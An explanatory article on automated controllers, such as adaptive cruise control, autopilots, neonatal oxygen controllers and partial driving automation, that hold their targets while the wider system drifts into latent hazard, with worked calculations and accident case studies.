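# Automated controllers that meet their targets while keeping a system in a hazardous state

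## How a system can be in danger when nothing has failed

An automated controller is a device, a program or an AI agent that measures something and acts to bring it to a target. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, an autopilot controls the altitude of an aircraft, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. People usually judge a controller by how closely it holds its target and how seldom it breaks down. A controller can do well on both measures while the larger system around it, such as a car with its driver and the traffic, or a power grid with its operators, is in a state where one ordinary disturbance would lead to serious harm. This has happened in aviation, medicine, finance and computing, but people in these fields have mostly not shared what they learned with one another.

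### The control loop and the meaning of "hazard"

A controller works in a loop. It takes a measurement, compares it with the target, acts, and measures again to see the effect. ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC), describes a loop whose inputs are the distance to the vehicles ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's commands. On an open road, ACC holds the speed the driver set. Behind a slower car, it holds a time gap, which is the distance to that car divided by the following car's speed.

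Tracking error is the difference between the target and the measured value. If the target is 45 m and the radar measures 43 m, the error is 2 m. Control effort is how much the controller is doing to hold its target, as a share of the most it can do. For ACC in traffic, that is the braking it applies as a share of the most it is allowed to apply. When effort reaches its limit, the controller saturates and can no longer hold the target. Neither tracking error nor control effort measures danger, and tracking error only measures how far a reading is from a target that somebody chose.

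The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard-analysis method STPA, describes accidents in which every part met its requirements. A car rental company in coastal Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded but left this out of the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

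Under Leveson's definition of a hazard, a system can be in a hazardous state even when nothing has failed. She defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that "will lead to a loss" when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Guidance from Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, repeats this definition and adds that a hazard belongs to the system, not to the environment or a broken element. Following another car too closely for an icy road is therefore a hazard, but the ice itself is not, because it is part of the environment. The loss is the event itself. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) counts death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure as losses.

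*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) defines a hazardous state as any state with a nonzero chance of turning into a loss. That covers every moving car, so distinguishing between states depends on the probabilities the paper then assigns to each one. Leveson's definition is stricter only if the "worst-case" conditions are limited. If they include a bridge falling onto the road, every state on the road is hazardous under that definition too.

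A system is in a latent hazard state when no harm is occurring, but a plausible disturbance, called the trigger, would lead to a loss that the available responses could not prevent. These responses include whatever the controller can still do and the backup, which is the person, device or spare capacity that must act when the controller cannot.

A hazardous state is different from a fault or a missed target, though everyday speech tends to confuse them. A fault is a part that does not work as built, such as a dead radar. A missed target is a tracking error too large to ignore. Either can occur without danger. If one of two duplicate sensors dies, the car has a fault but may be as safe to drive as before for the moment. If the lead car pulls away and the gap grows to 60 m against a target of 45 m, adaptive cruise control (ACC) has missed its target by 15 m, and the car is safer as a result.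 A car can also be one event away from a crash while every part works and ACC holds the target gap to the centimetre.

Three sets of states define a latent hazard precisely. T is the set of all states in which the controller meets its target, and N is the set of all states with no present harm. R, the recoverable set, is the set of all states from which the available responses can still prevent a loss, for a stated range of triggers. A latent hazard state is in N but outside R, and the ones that are hard to notice are also in T. An operator can check T on the instruments and N by looking around, but R depends on what would happen next, so no gauge shows it unless someone has worked out R and built a gauge for it. The margin is the distance from the present state to the edge of R, in stated units such as metres or seconds.

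Whether a state belongs to R depends on which triggers and which backup we assume. Harsher triggers shrink R, and a faster or stronger backup enlarges it. A claim that the system can recover is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both. Engineers compute R formally for some systems, but school physics is enough for the two-car case.

The subject has no settled name. Safety engineers talk about hazards without failures, while computer scientists talk about vulnerable states. VTT, the Finnish research centre, lists a hazard as "a precursor state to a loss". The car industry has a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers harm from functions that work as designed.

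### Two cars at 30 metres per second

Two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) in the rear car holds a time gap of exactly 1.5 s, which is 45 m at this speed. The lead car then brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², which is hard but not exceptional. *A Note on the Security of ITS* (Sayad Haghighi, 2023) uses Australian road tests in which about 600 vehicles braked from 100 km/h at between 7.7 and 11.9 m/s².

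A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops, so the lead car stops in 56 m. The rear car first travels at full speed for a delay t and only then brakes. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

v·t + v²/(2 × rear car's braking) − v²/(2 × lead car's braking).

This shortcut compares only the two stopping points, so in principle it can miss a collision between cars that are both still moving. Sayad Haghighi checked it against the full equations of motion for every pairing of the 600 vehicles, with delays from zero to 2.5 s, and found no disagreement in almost 360,000 runs.

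With a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 3.5 m/s², ACC alone covers 15 m before it brakes and 129 m while braking. The lead car travels 56 m as it stops, so ACC needs a gap of about 87 m. The gap is only 45 m, and the car hits the stationary lead car at roughly 17 m/s. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s², as hard as the lead car, needs only the distance covered while reacting: 45 m for a reaction time of 1.5 s, and 75 m for 2.5 s. The 45 m gap is therefore just enough for the quicker driver and 30 m too short for the slower one. In all these cases, the tracking error is zero when the lead car starts to brake.

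The time gap is ordinary. ISO 15622 allows settings down to 0.8 s and requires at least one between 1.5 and 2.2 s. The braking figure also comes from the standard. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019) reports that the standard limits ACC braking to 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. The next edition of the standard, *Intelligent transport systems*, was still a draft under ballot in mid-2026. The half-second delay is somewhat optimistic. Tordeux and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 1 s for ACC, and *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*, a study of commercial driver-assistance systems, reports about 1 s for ACC tuned for comfort. A 1 s delay would raise the 87 m to 102 m.

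Two simplifications matter more. The driver figures assume that ACC does nothing while the driver reacts, although it would already be slowing the car, and the 87 m assumes that ACC reaches full braking at once. The standard also limits how fast the braking may build up, to 2.5 m/s³ at speeds above 20 m/s, according to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020). The table gives the gap needed with and without that limit, and generously assumes that the driver reaches 8 m/s² instantly.

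| Who brakes | ACC reaches 3.5 m/s² at once | ACC braking builds up at 2.5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| ACC alone | 87 m | 108 m |
| Driver alone, after 1.5 s | 45 m | 45 m |
| Driver alone, after 2.5 s | 75 m | 75 m |
| ACC, then the driver after 1.5 s | 31 m | 40 m |
| ACC, then the driver after 2.5 s | 45 m | 56 m |

The 108 m is somewhat high because the standard lets ACC brake harder as the car slows. But even braking at the full 5 m/s² from 20 m/s downward would shorten the distance by only 17 m, less than the 21 m that the slow build-up adds, so 87 m is still a low estimate for ACC alone. With ACC already braking in the realistic way, a driver has just under 1.8 s to start braking hard. Whether this car, at this speed and with this gap, is in a latent hazard state depends on whether the driver would do so in time.

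The gap needed depends on the driver assumed. UN Regulation 157, which governs approval of cars that drive themselves on motorways without strict supervision, contains a model of a competent and careful human driver. According to Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, this driver has a reaction time of 0.75 s, followed by braking that builds to 7.59 m/s² over 0.6 s. Behind the same lead car, the model driver would need a gap of about 33 m. It also keeps a gap of 2 s, or 60 m at this speed, which leaves a margin of about 27 m.

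The trigger matters just as much. From 45 m, ACC alone can cope with a lead car that brakes at up to about 4.6 m/s². Most braking in traffic is gentler than that, so a driver can use the system for years without seeing it reach that limit.

A longer time-gap setting would not fix this, because the distance it provides grows in proportion to speed, while the difference between the two cars' stopping distances grows with the square of speed. With braking fixed at 3.5 m/s², a 1.5 s gap is enough for ACC alone up to about 12 m/s. (That speed is higher if the car is allowed to brake harder when moving slowly.) At 30 m/s, even a 2.2 s gap gives only 66 m, and ACC alone would need 2.9 s, or 87 m. On a motorway, ACC therefore depends on its backup at every usual setting.

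Tests on real cars support this. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, examined drives with a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius, and found braking limits that tighten as speed rises. They also had a car running Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, approach a vehicle stopped at a red light, once with a generous braking limit and once with a tight one. The car stopped with the generous limit, but with the tight one the driver had to take over at 10 m/s, when the gap was already unsafe. In another drive, a wave of congestion on a highway forced a human driver to brake at about 5 m/s², almost double the limit Zhou and colleagues had seen in the ACC data. Nobody crashed, but they doubt that ACC would have avoided a crash. In the two-car example, a lead car braking at 5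 m/s² would already require a gap of 54 m.

Manufacturers acknowledge much of this. Volvo's *Adaptive Cruise Control and collision warning* puts ACC's braking limit at about 40% of the car's capacity and describes a light and a sound that alert the driver when more is needed. The 2022 Ram manual from Mopar describes an alert that flashes "BRAKE!" when the system predicts that its maximum braking will not hold the set distance. Both warnings appear only once the need for harder braking has arisen. When the car is following steadily at 45 m, it needs almost no braking and no warning appears, though the margin is the same as it will be just before the lead car brakes.

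### Neighbouring problems

Most traditional safety analysis starts with component failure. It looks for parts that may break and the events that would follow. But a more reliable ACC would only hold the unsafe 45 m gap more reliably. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, when they applied Leveson's definition to AI coding agents inside the companies that develop them. They set aside fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed parts, because that method misses hazardous states that arise from interactions. One hazard on their list is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the deployed model can do, which may occur while every safeguard is working as built. Failures can still trigger an accident when a system is already in a hazardous state. For example, a burst tyre could slow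 the lead car suddenly, just as its driver could by braking.

This problem also differs from exploiting a loophole, where a controller meets its target as written but in a way its designers would reject as soon as they saw it. For example, a phone system told to shorten the queue might hang up on callers. Adaptive cruise control holding a 45 m gap does what the driver asked for, in the way the driver intended, and the driver would ask for it again. The hazard arises because the target leaves out something that matters for safety.

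Accepted risk is harder to separate from this kind of danger. Someone knows about the state, has judged how likely the trigger is, and carries the risk on purpose. A manufacturer could fairly say this of adaptive cruise control (ACC), since ISO 15622 requires the owner's manual to state how hard the system can brake, and the manuals tell the driver to brake when necessary. But the acceptance assumes a driver who is watching the road and can brake hard in under two seconds. If that driver's attention drifts, the risk is no longer the one that anybody accepted, even though the speed, the gap and the tracking error have not changed.

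## Compensation that hides a worsening condition until the controller runs out of range

The 45 m gap behind the lead car was too short for ACC alone from the beginning, and it stayed the same while both cars drove steadily. In other systems the margin starts ample and shrinks, because a condition outside the controller slowly worsens while the controller cancels its effect. On a cold night, for example, an electric heater with a thermostat runs harder as the air outside cools, and the room stays at 20 °C. The thermometer reads the same at three in the morning as at dusk, but by then the heater may be at full power, and any further cooling outside will lower the room's temperature.

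### How integral feedback cancels a growing disturbance

Many controllers that hold a steady target use integral feedback. They keep a running total of the tracking error and set their output in proportion to that total, so the output stops changing only when the error is zero. If a disturbance pushes the reading slightly above the target, the controller lowers its output until the reading comes back. If the disturbance keeps growing, the output keeps falling to compensate, and the reading barely moves while the output approaches its limit.

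A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let y be the reading, r the fixed target, u the controller's output and d the disturbance, all in the same units, with y = u + d. Integral feedback means that

du/dt = K(r − y),

where K is the gain, which sets how quickly the controller reacts. The disturbance starts at zero and grows at a constant rate c. Writing e for the error r − y, we get

de/dt = −du/dt − dd/dt = −Ke − c.

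The error stops changing when Ke = −c, so the reading settles slightly above the target, by c/K. Substituting Ke = −c into the first equation gives du/dt = −c, which means the output falls as fast as the disturbance rises.

Suppose c is 0.5 units per minute, K is 10 per minute, and the controller can move its output by at most 100 units. The error settles at 0.05 within about half a minute and stays there for about 200 minutes. Then the output reaches its limit, and the error grows by 0.5 every minute. The table also gives the error for a controller that switches off at its limit, which makes its output jump back to its starting value.

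| Minute | Disturbance | Control effort, if held at the limit | Error, if held at the limit | Error, if the controller switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 199 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 100.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 210 | 105 | 100 | 5 | 105 |

A tighter controller makes the worsening condition harder to detect from the error. Doubling K halves the error to 0.025, but the output still reaches its limit after 200 minutes, because that time depends only on c and the range of 100 units. A cruder controller, whose output is proportional to the present error, would give more warning. With a proportional gain of 10, its error is one eleventh of the disturbance, or 4.5 units at minute 100 and 9.1 at minute 200. Engineers add integral feedback to remove this standing error, which also removes the warning it provides.

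The disturbance can still be tracked through the control effort, because the controller's output must equal r − d as long as y stays at r. Halfway to saturation, the error is the same as it was after one minute, but the effort is at 50%.

The system can leave the recoverable set well before the controller saturates. Suppose that harm begins at an error of 5 and that a repair takes 30 minutes. Harm then begins at minute 210, so the repair must start by minute 180. After that, the system is in a latent hazard state, though the error is still 0.05 and the controller has 20 minutes of range left. Continued growth of the same disturbance is enough to trigger the harm. An operator who watches only the reading sees the first change at minute 200, 10 minutes before harm begins and too late to complete the repair.

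### Two autopilots

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. The autopilot held altitude and course, and a linked system moved the throttles to hold speed. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next. After some turbulence, the throttles moved forward and three engines responded. The fourth, the outer engine on the right wing, stayed at low power and went out about a minute and a half later. The remaining engines pushed harder on the left than on the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

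The autopilot resisted with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing panels that roll an aircraft. The captain's control wheel turned as the autopilot moved these panels, so its angle directly showed how much roll control the autopilot was applying. The autopilot did not control the rudder, the tail surface that pilots use to counter uneven thrust.

| Time | Control wheel, turned to the left | Bank |
|---|---|---|
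| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

Until the control wheel reached its limit, the aircraft held its altitude and its wings stayed nearly level. Its heading changed by only about 4° in almost three minutes. The crew could see the airspeed falling, and the captain concentrated on that. The wheel was the only thing in the cockpit that showed the growing imbalance, but pilots do not normally include it in their instrument scan, and the captain did not have his hands on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

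Masking explains less of the last minute. From 10:13:58 the aircraft was rolling to the right, and the captain did not notice the roll on the attitude indicator, which was next to the airspeed indicator. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Over the next few seconds the wheel returned to the centre and then turned to the right, the way the aircraft was already rolling. The 747 rolled upside down and dived into cloud, and the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and the forces of the dive tore off parts of the tail.

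The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The board considered fatigue because it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence did not support it. The procedure in Boeing's training manual was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred and then disconnect the autopilot. The rudder had plenty of range left to compensate for the lost thrust, and the captain had more than three minutes to follow the procedure. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both crews had restarted it and carried on.

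The autopilot's corrections also made the disturbance worse. Holding the wings level against the uneven thrust made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. The calculation above leaves this effect out. If each unit of control effort adds 0.01 units per minute to the growth of the disturbance, the controller saturates after about 110 minutes instead of 200. The error at saturation is still only 0.15.

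Ice caused the disturbance in the second accident. On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120, crashed on its approach to Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice began to degrade the aircraft's performance about five minutes before the loss of control. The pilots may not have been able to see it. During those minutes, the autopilot flew the descents and turns while the pilots changed power and speed on instructions from air traffic control. All these deliberate changes made a gradual loss of lift hard to notice.

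Air traffic control then asked for 150 knots. The published stall speed with flaps retracted was 114 knots, which left an apparent margin of 36 knots. With ice on the wings, the aircraft began to go out of control at about 156 knots. The stall warning did not help because its designers had set it for a clean wing, which would have stalled when it met the air at an angle of 18°. The warning activated at about 10°, but wind tunnel tests found that a wing section with a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge can stall at 5° or 6°. Some other aircraft gave the warning earlier when the crew turned on the ice protection, but *Embraer EMB-120RT*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that no regulation required this.

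The final sequence took about 14 seconds. The autopilot was making a left turn and holding 4,000 feet when the bank steepened beyond what the turn required. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter it. In this mode it never commanded a bank of much more than 25°, but the cockpit had no warning of a steeper bank until 45°, when the autopilot disconnected as designed. It had been holding the wheel 18° to the right. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung to 19° left and the bank went from 45° to about 140°, nearly upside down. Simulator tests indicated that, until the autopilot disconnected, the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air.

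The pilots could have seen the control wheel turning against the direction of the turn, but it moved no more than 10° until about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, and they were busy adding power to stop the airspeed falling. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and responded in time. It compared the accident with Westair Flight 7233, another EMB-120 in icing conditions, whose pilots felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves. Their plane dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. The comparison only partly supports the NTSB's conclusion, because the Westair crew had also turned on the deicing boots, the rubber strips that inflate to break ice off the wings.

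Comair 3272 fits the calculation less well than China Airlines 006. For several seconds the aircraft visibly banked more than the autopilot commanded, and a separate safety limit on bank angle ended the compensation regardless of the autopilot's remaining range. The autopilot hid the roll only briefly, and the sudden handover caused much of the harm.

Many other factors contributed to the accident. The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the FAA, for setting inadequate standards for icing certification and minimum speeds, and for failing to ensure that airlines adopted a newer deicing procedure. Embraer's revised manual told pilots to turn on the deicing boots at the first sign of ice, but Comair still told them to wait for a quarter to half an inch of ice. Comair's guidance on minimum speeds was also unclear, and the crew accepted 150 knots without extending the flaps. In the last seconds,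 the right engine produced much more power than the left, which strengthened the roll. In simulations, adding power earlier or more evenly avoided the upset, and the uneven power would not have caused one without the ice. The FAA lists six earlier icing incidents with the EMB-120, all involving roll upsets.

### Oxygen for preterm infants

Babies born very early often need extra oxygen, but both too little and too much can harm them. In automated oxygen control, a sensor on the skin measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and the controller adjusts the fraction of oxygen in the gas the baby breathes, from 0.21 (ordinary air) to 1.0. If a baby's lungs get worse, the controller might raise the fraction from 0.30 to 0.60 and keep blood oxygen at 92% throughout. Control effort would meanwhile rise from 11% to 49% of the available range.

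Staff who adjust the oxygen by hand struggle to keep babies in the target range. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which babies spent only 16 to 64% of the time in range. It also cites a meta-analysis of 13 trials with 343 patients, in which automatic control kept babies in range for longer and reduced the extremes. Another review, *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, reports fewer prolonged episodes of low oxygen and fewer adjustments by staff under automatic control. The controllers do this without supplying more oxygen overall. *Oxidant Stress, Hyperoxia/Hypoxia and Neonatal Respiratory Disorders* describes a randomised crossover study of ventilated infants in which the median oxygen fraction over 24 hours was 0.32 under automatic control and 0.37 under manual control.

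*Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* raises the concern that a controller which keeps increasing the oxygen may hide a baby's deterioration and delay more urgent treatment, but it does not measure how often this happens. Most of this research measures time in range, which is also the primary outcome in the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*. Time in range cannot reveal the problem, because a controller that hid every deterioration perfectly would score 100%. The meta-analysis also compares the average oxygen fraction, but it is hard to tell from a group average whether one baby's need for oxygen doubled in an afternoon.

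Clinical outcomes are a better test, but few had been reported until recently. Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough (2025), in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, found none for babies on non-invasive support, and little evidence on prolonged use. In the largest trial so far, *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,082 extremely preterm infants in 32 intensive care units to routine manual control, either alone or with automatic control added. Death or one of three serious complications occurred in 39% of the automatic group and 41% of the manual group, a difference that chance could easily explain. In each group 9% died, at similar ages and from similar causes. There were 197 serious adverse events with automatic control and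 192 without. Staff also reported four serious incidents involving the software, none of which caused apparent harm.

The automatic group did not have more deaths, which is the best evidence against the worry that automatic control hides deterioration until it is too late to treat. This does not rule out a small or rare effect. The trial stopped early because recruitment was poor, and its result is compatible with odds of a bad outcome anywhere from 35% lower to 24% higher under automatic control. None of its endpoints measured how long staff took to notice that a baby was getting worse. The nurses also continued their routine manual control, so the trial tested automatic control with attentive nurses as a backup. Its result may not apply to a unit that uses automation to justify having fewer nurses.

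### When compensation does harm

Engineers and doctors can fairly reply that controllers are meant to cancel disturbances. In the calculation, the error reaches the harmful level of 5 after ten minutes without a controller and after 210 minutes with integral feedback, which leaves ample time for a thirty-minute repair. On China Airlines 006, the autopilot kept the wings level for more than two minutes after the engine failed to respond, and the NTSB thought the crew had more than enough time to act. Automated oxygen control prevents many episodes of low oxygen that babies would have under manual control. Most successful compensation also leaves no accident report, so a collection of accidents makes compensation look more dangerous than it is.

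Compensation gives people extra time, which is useful for most disturbances because they are temporary or somebody eventually repairs them. But the people who could use that time have to know that they need to. Compensation becomes harmful when nobody notices the control effort, even if it is visible. In the 747, the control wheel showed the effort, but the captain was neither looking at it nor holding it. A baby's oxygen fraction is easier to follow because nurses and doctors already treat a rising need for oxygen as a sign of illness. Power grids have a similar problem with transformers that adjust themselves to hold the voltage steady, and alarms on control effort are one remedy.

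An abrupt handover is dangerous even when operators can see how much the controller is compensating. A ventilator that reaches 100% oxygen can keep supplying it while staff respond, so the baby's blood oxygen falls only as fast as the illness worsens. When an autopilot disconnects, all its corrections stop at once, and the pilots take over with the controls already moving the wrong way. After the Comair accident, the NTSB recommended an audible warning as soon as the bank exceeds what the autopilot can command. It also recommended that pilots of propeller-driven airliners fly by hand whenever they turn on the anti-ice systems. Hand flying adds work during the already busy approach, but it prevents the autopilot from building up a hidden correction that would be lost when it disconnects. Boeing's procedure for a failed engine has much the same effect with less work. The pilot centres the wheel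 with the rudder before disconnecting the autopilot, so that the autopilot is applying almost no correction when it disconnects.

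## Driver assistance that works while the driver stops being a reliable backup

In the 747 and the EMB-120, the control wheel turned as the autopilot worked harder, which an attentive pilot could notice. Driver assistance can lose its ability to prevent a crash without any such sign. If its sensors do not recognise a stopped car ahead, the system holds its speed and lane until impact, with almost no tracking error and little control effort. Only the driver can prevent the crash, and drivers tend to watch the road less when the system is on.

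### What the driver still has to do

Partial automation (SAE Level 2) combines ACC with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver must watch the road, notice whatever the system misses, and take over in time. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Its hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works at up to 113 mph on most roads with clear lane markings.

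The car also has automatic emergency braking, which is separate from ACC's gentler braking and brakes hard if a collision is close and the driver has not responded. Neither system was likely to stop the car for a stationary vehicle on a motorway at night. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors may misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and that unnecessary braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that ACC was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

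Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the radar and camera together give the highest of six confidence levels. Ford said it would not expect any current system of this kind to reach that level for a stationary vehicle when the approaching car is travelling at high speed in the dark. In those conditions, whether the car is inside the recoverable set depends almost entirely on the driver. If the driver looks down at a screen for long enough, the car enters a latent hazard state.

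### Why good performance weakens the backup

Manual driving keeps a person busy and gives them constant feedback. Partial automation removes much of this work and leaves the driver to watch for rare events, which people do badly. The NTSB cites research from several industries in which people who monitored automation became complacent and less vigilant.

Rarity alone makes hazards harder to see. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short driving clips in a laboratory, half of which contained a hazard, and viewers reached 80% accuracy after seeing a clip for a quarter to half a second. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, and viewers missed 57% of them. The viewers were looking at the screen and had nothing else to do. A driver whose car has handled the last thousand kilometres without help has even less reason to expect a hazard.

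Experience also changes what drivers believe the system can do. After many uneventful trips on straight, quiet roads, they may reasonably conclude that it can handle such roads. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving by hand, and thought it safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the three manufacturers.

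Studies on real roads find the same tendency in behaviour. In Gaspar and Carney's (2019) study of everyday driving and Morando and colleagues' (2021) study of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were longer with partial automation than in manual driving. In four-week field trials by Reagan and colleagues (2021, 2025), drivers used phones and in-car screens more when the automation was on. The NTSB reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so its summary does not establish how much less reliable the driver becomes as a backup.

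Part of the difference may come from road conditions, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they do so mostly in easy traffic, they might have looked away more there anyway. An interview study of Tesla drivers by Lin and colleagues (2018) suggests that they disengage from driving where they judge the risk to be low. But the 2025 trial also compared two generations of one manufacturer's system, and drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. This is better evidence that good performance itself makes the driver a less reliable backup, because drivers paid less attention when the system needed less help.

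Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. Victor and colleagues (2018) describe drivers who watched the hazard with their hands on the wheel but still expected the car to deal with it. A gaze-tracking camera would classify these drivers as attentive.

### Failures without a warning

Much research on automated driving tests how quickly people respond when the car asks them to take over. But in a silent failure, the system misses a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and gives no warning. The cause can be a fault or a known limit, such as Ford's 65 mph cut-off.

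Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Each driver met six silent failures on a city route, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 s, but drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events. They took over less often at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

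These drivers had practised one silent failure before meeting six more in a single drive. On a real road they might meet none for years, so they were probably more alert than usual in the simulator. They also faced no risk of injury, which may have made them less alert. The study shows that drivers can miss hazards even when they have reason to expect them, but it cannot give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

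Wang and colleagues also tested displays projected onto the road scene. Boxes around detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation, because a missing box could show that the system had missed a pedestrian. A line showing the car's planned path raised drivers' trust by about 16 points, against an overall average of 46, but did not clearly improve their awareness. No display had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over, though drivers with better awareness took over more often. A display that raises trust without improving awareness could make the driver a less reliable backup.

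### Two crashes in Ford cars

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane, and the NTSB could not establish why. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 s. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it 5 to 15 s earlier. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

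The Ford's driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles, and showed no signs of intoxication. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column recorded where he was looking in the last five seconds.

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s |
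| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s |

A car at this speed needs about 70 m to stop at 8 m/s², the hard braking rate used for the two-car example. To stop in time, the driver had to start braking 2.1 s before the expected impact. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, he had to recognise the danger 3.6 s before the expected impact. His first recorded look at the road began at that moment and lasted 0.4 s. By his second look, he could no longer have stopped in time, though he might still have slowed down or swerved.

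The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 s normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 s, glance up for 0.2 s and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road 4% of the time without ever receiving an alert. If a driver kept ignoring the alerts, they would become more urgent and the system would eventually slow the car, but a brief glance was enough to prevent this.

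The system had alerted the driver 29 s and 8 s before impact, each time after he had looked away for 5 or 8 s, depending on where he was looking. The NTSB added these periods to the 4 s in the final record and calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 s of the last 30 s. This is slightly off, because most of the look that caused the first alert came before the 30 s began. The records show that he looked away for at least 10 s in that window, but they do not cover all of it. He told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", and he may have believed it, since he was looking up every second or two.

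The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing both men. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have blocked the Mach-E driver's view of them for part of the approach.

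The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. The monitor recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a picture from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone for other use.

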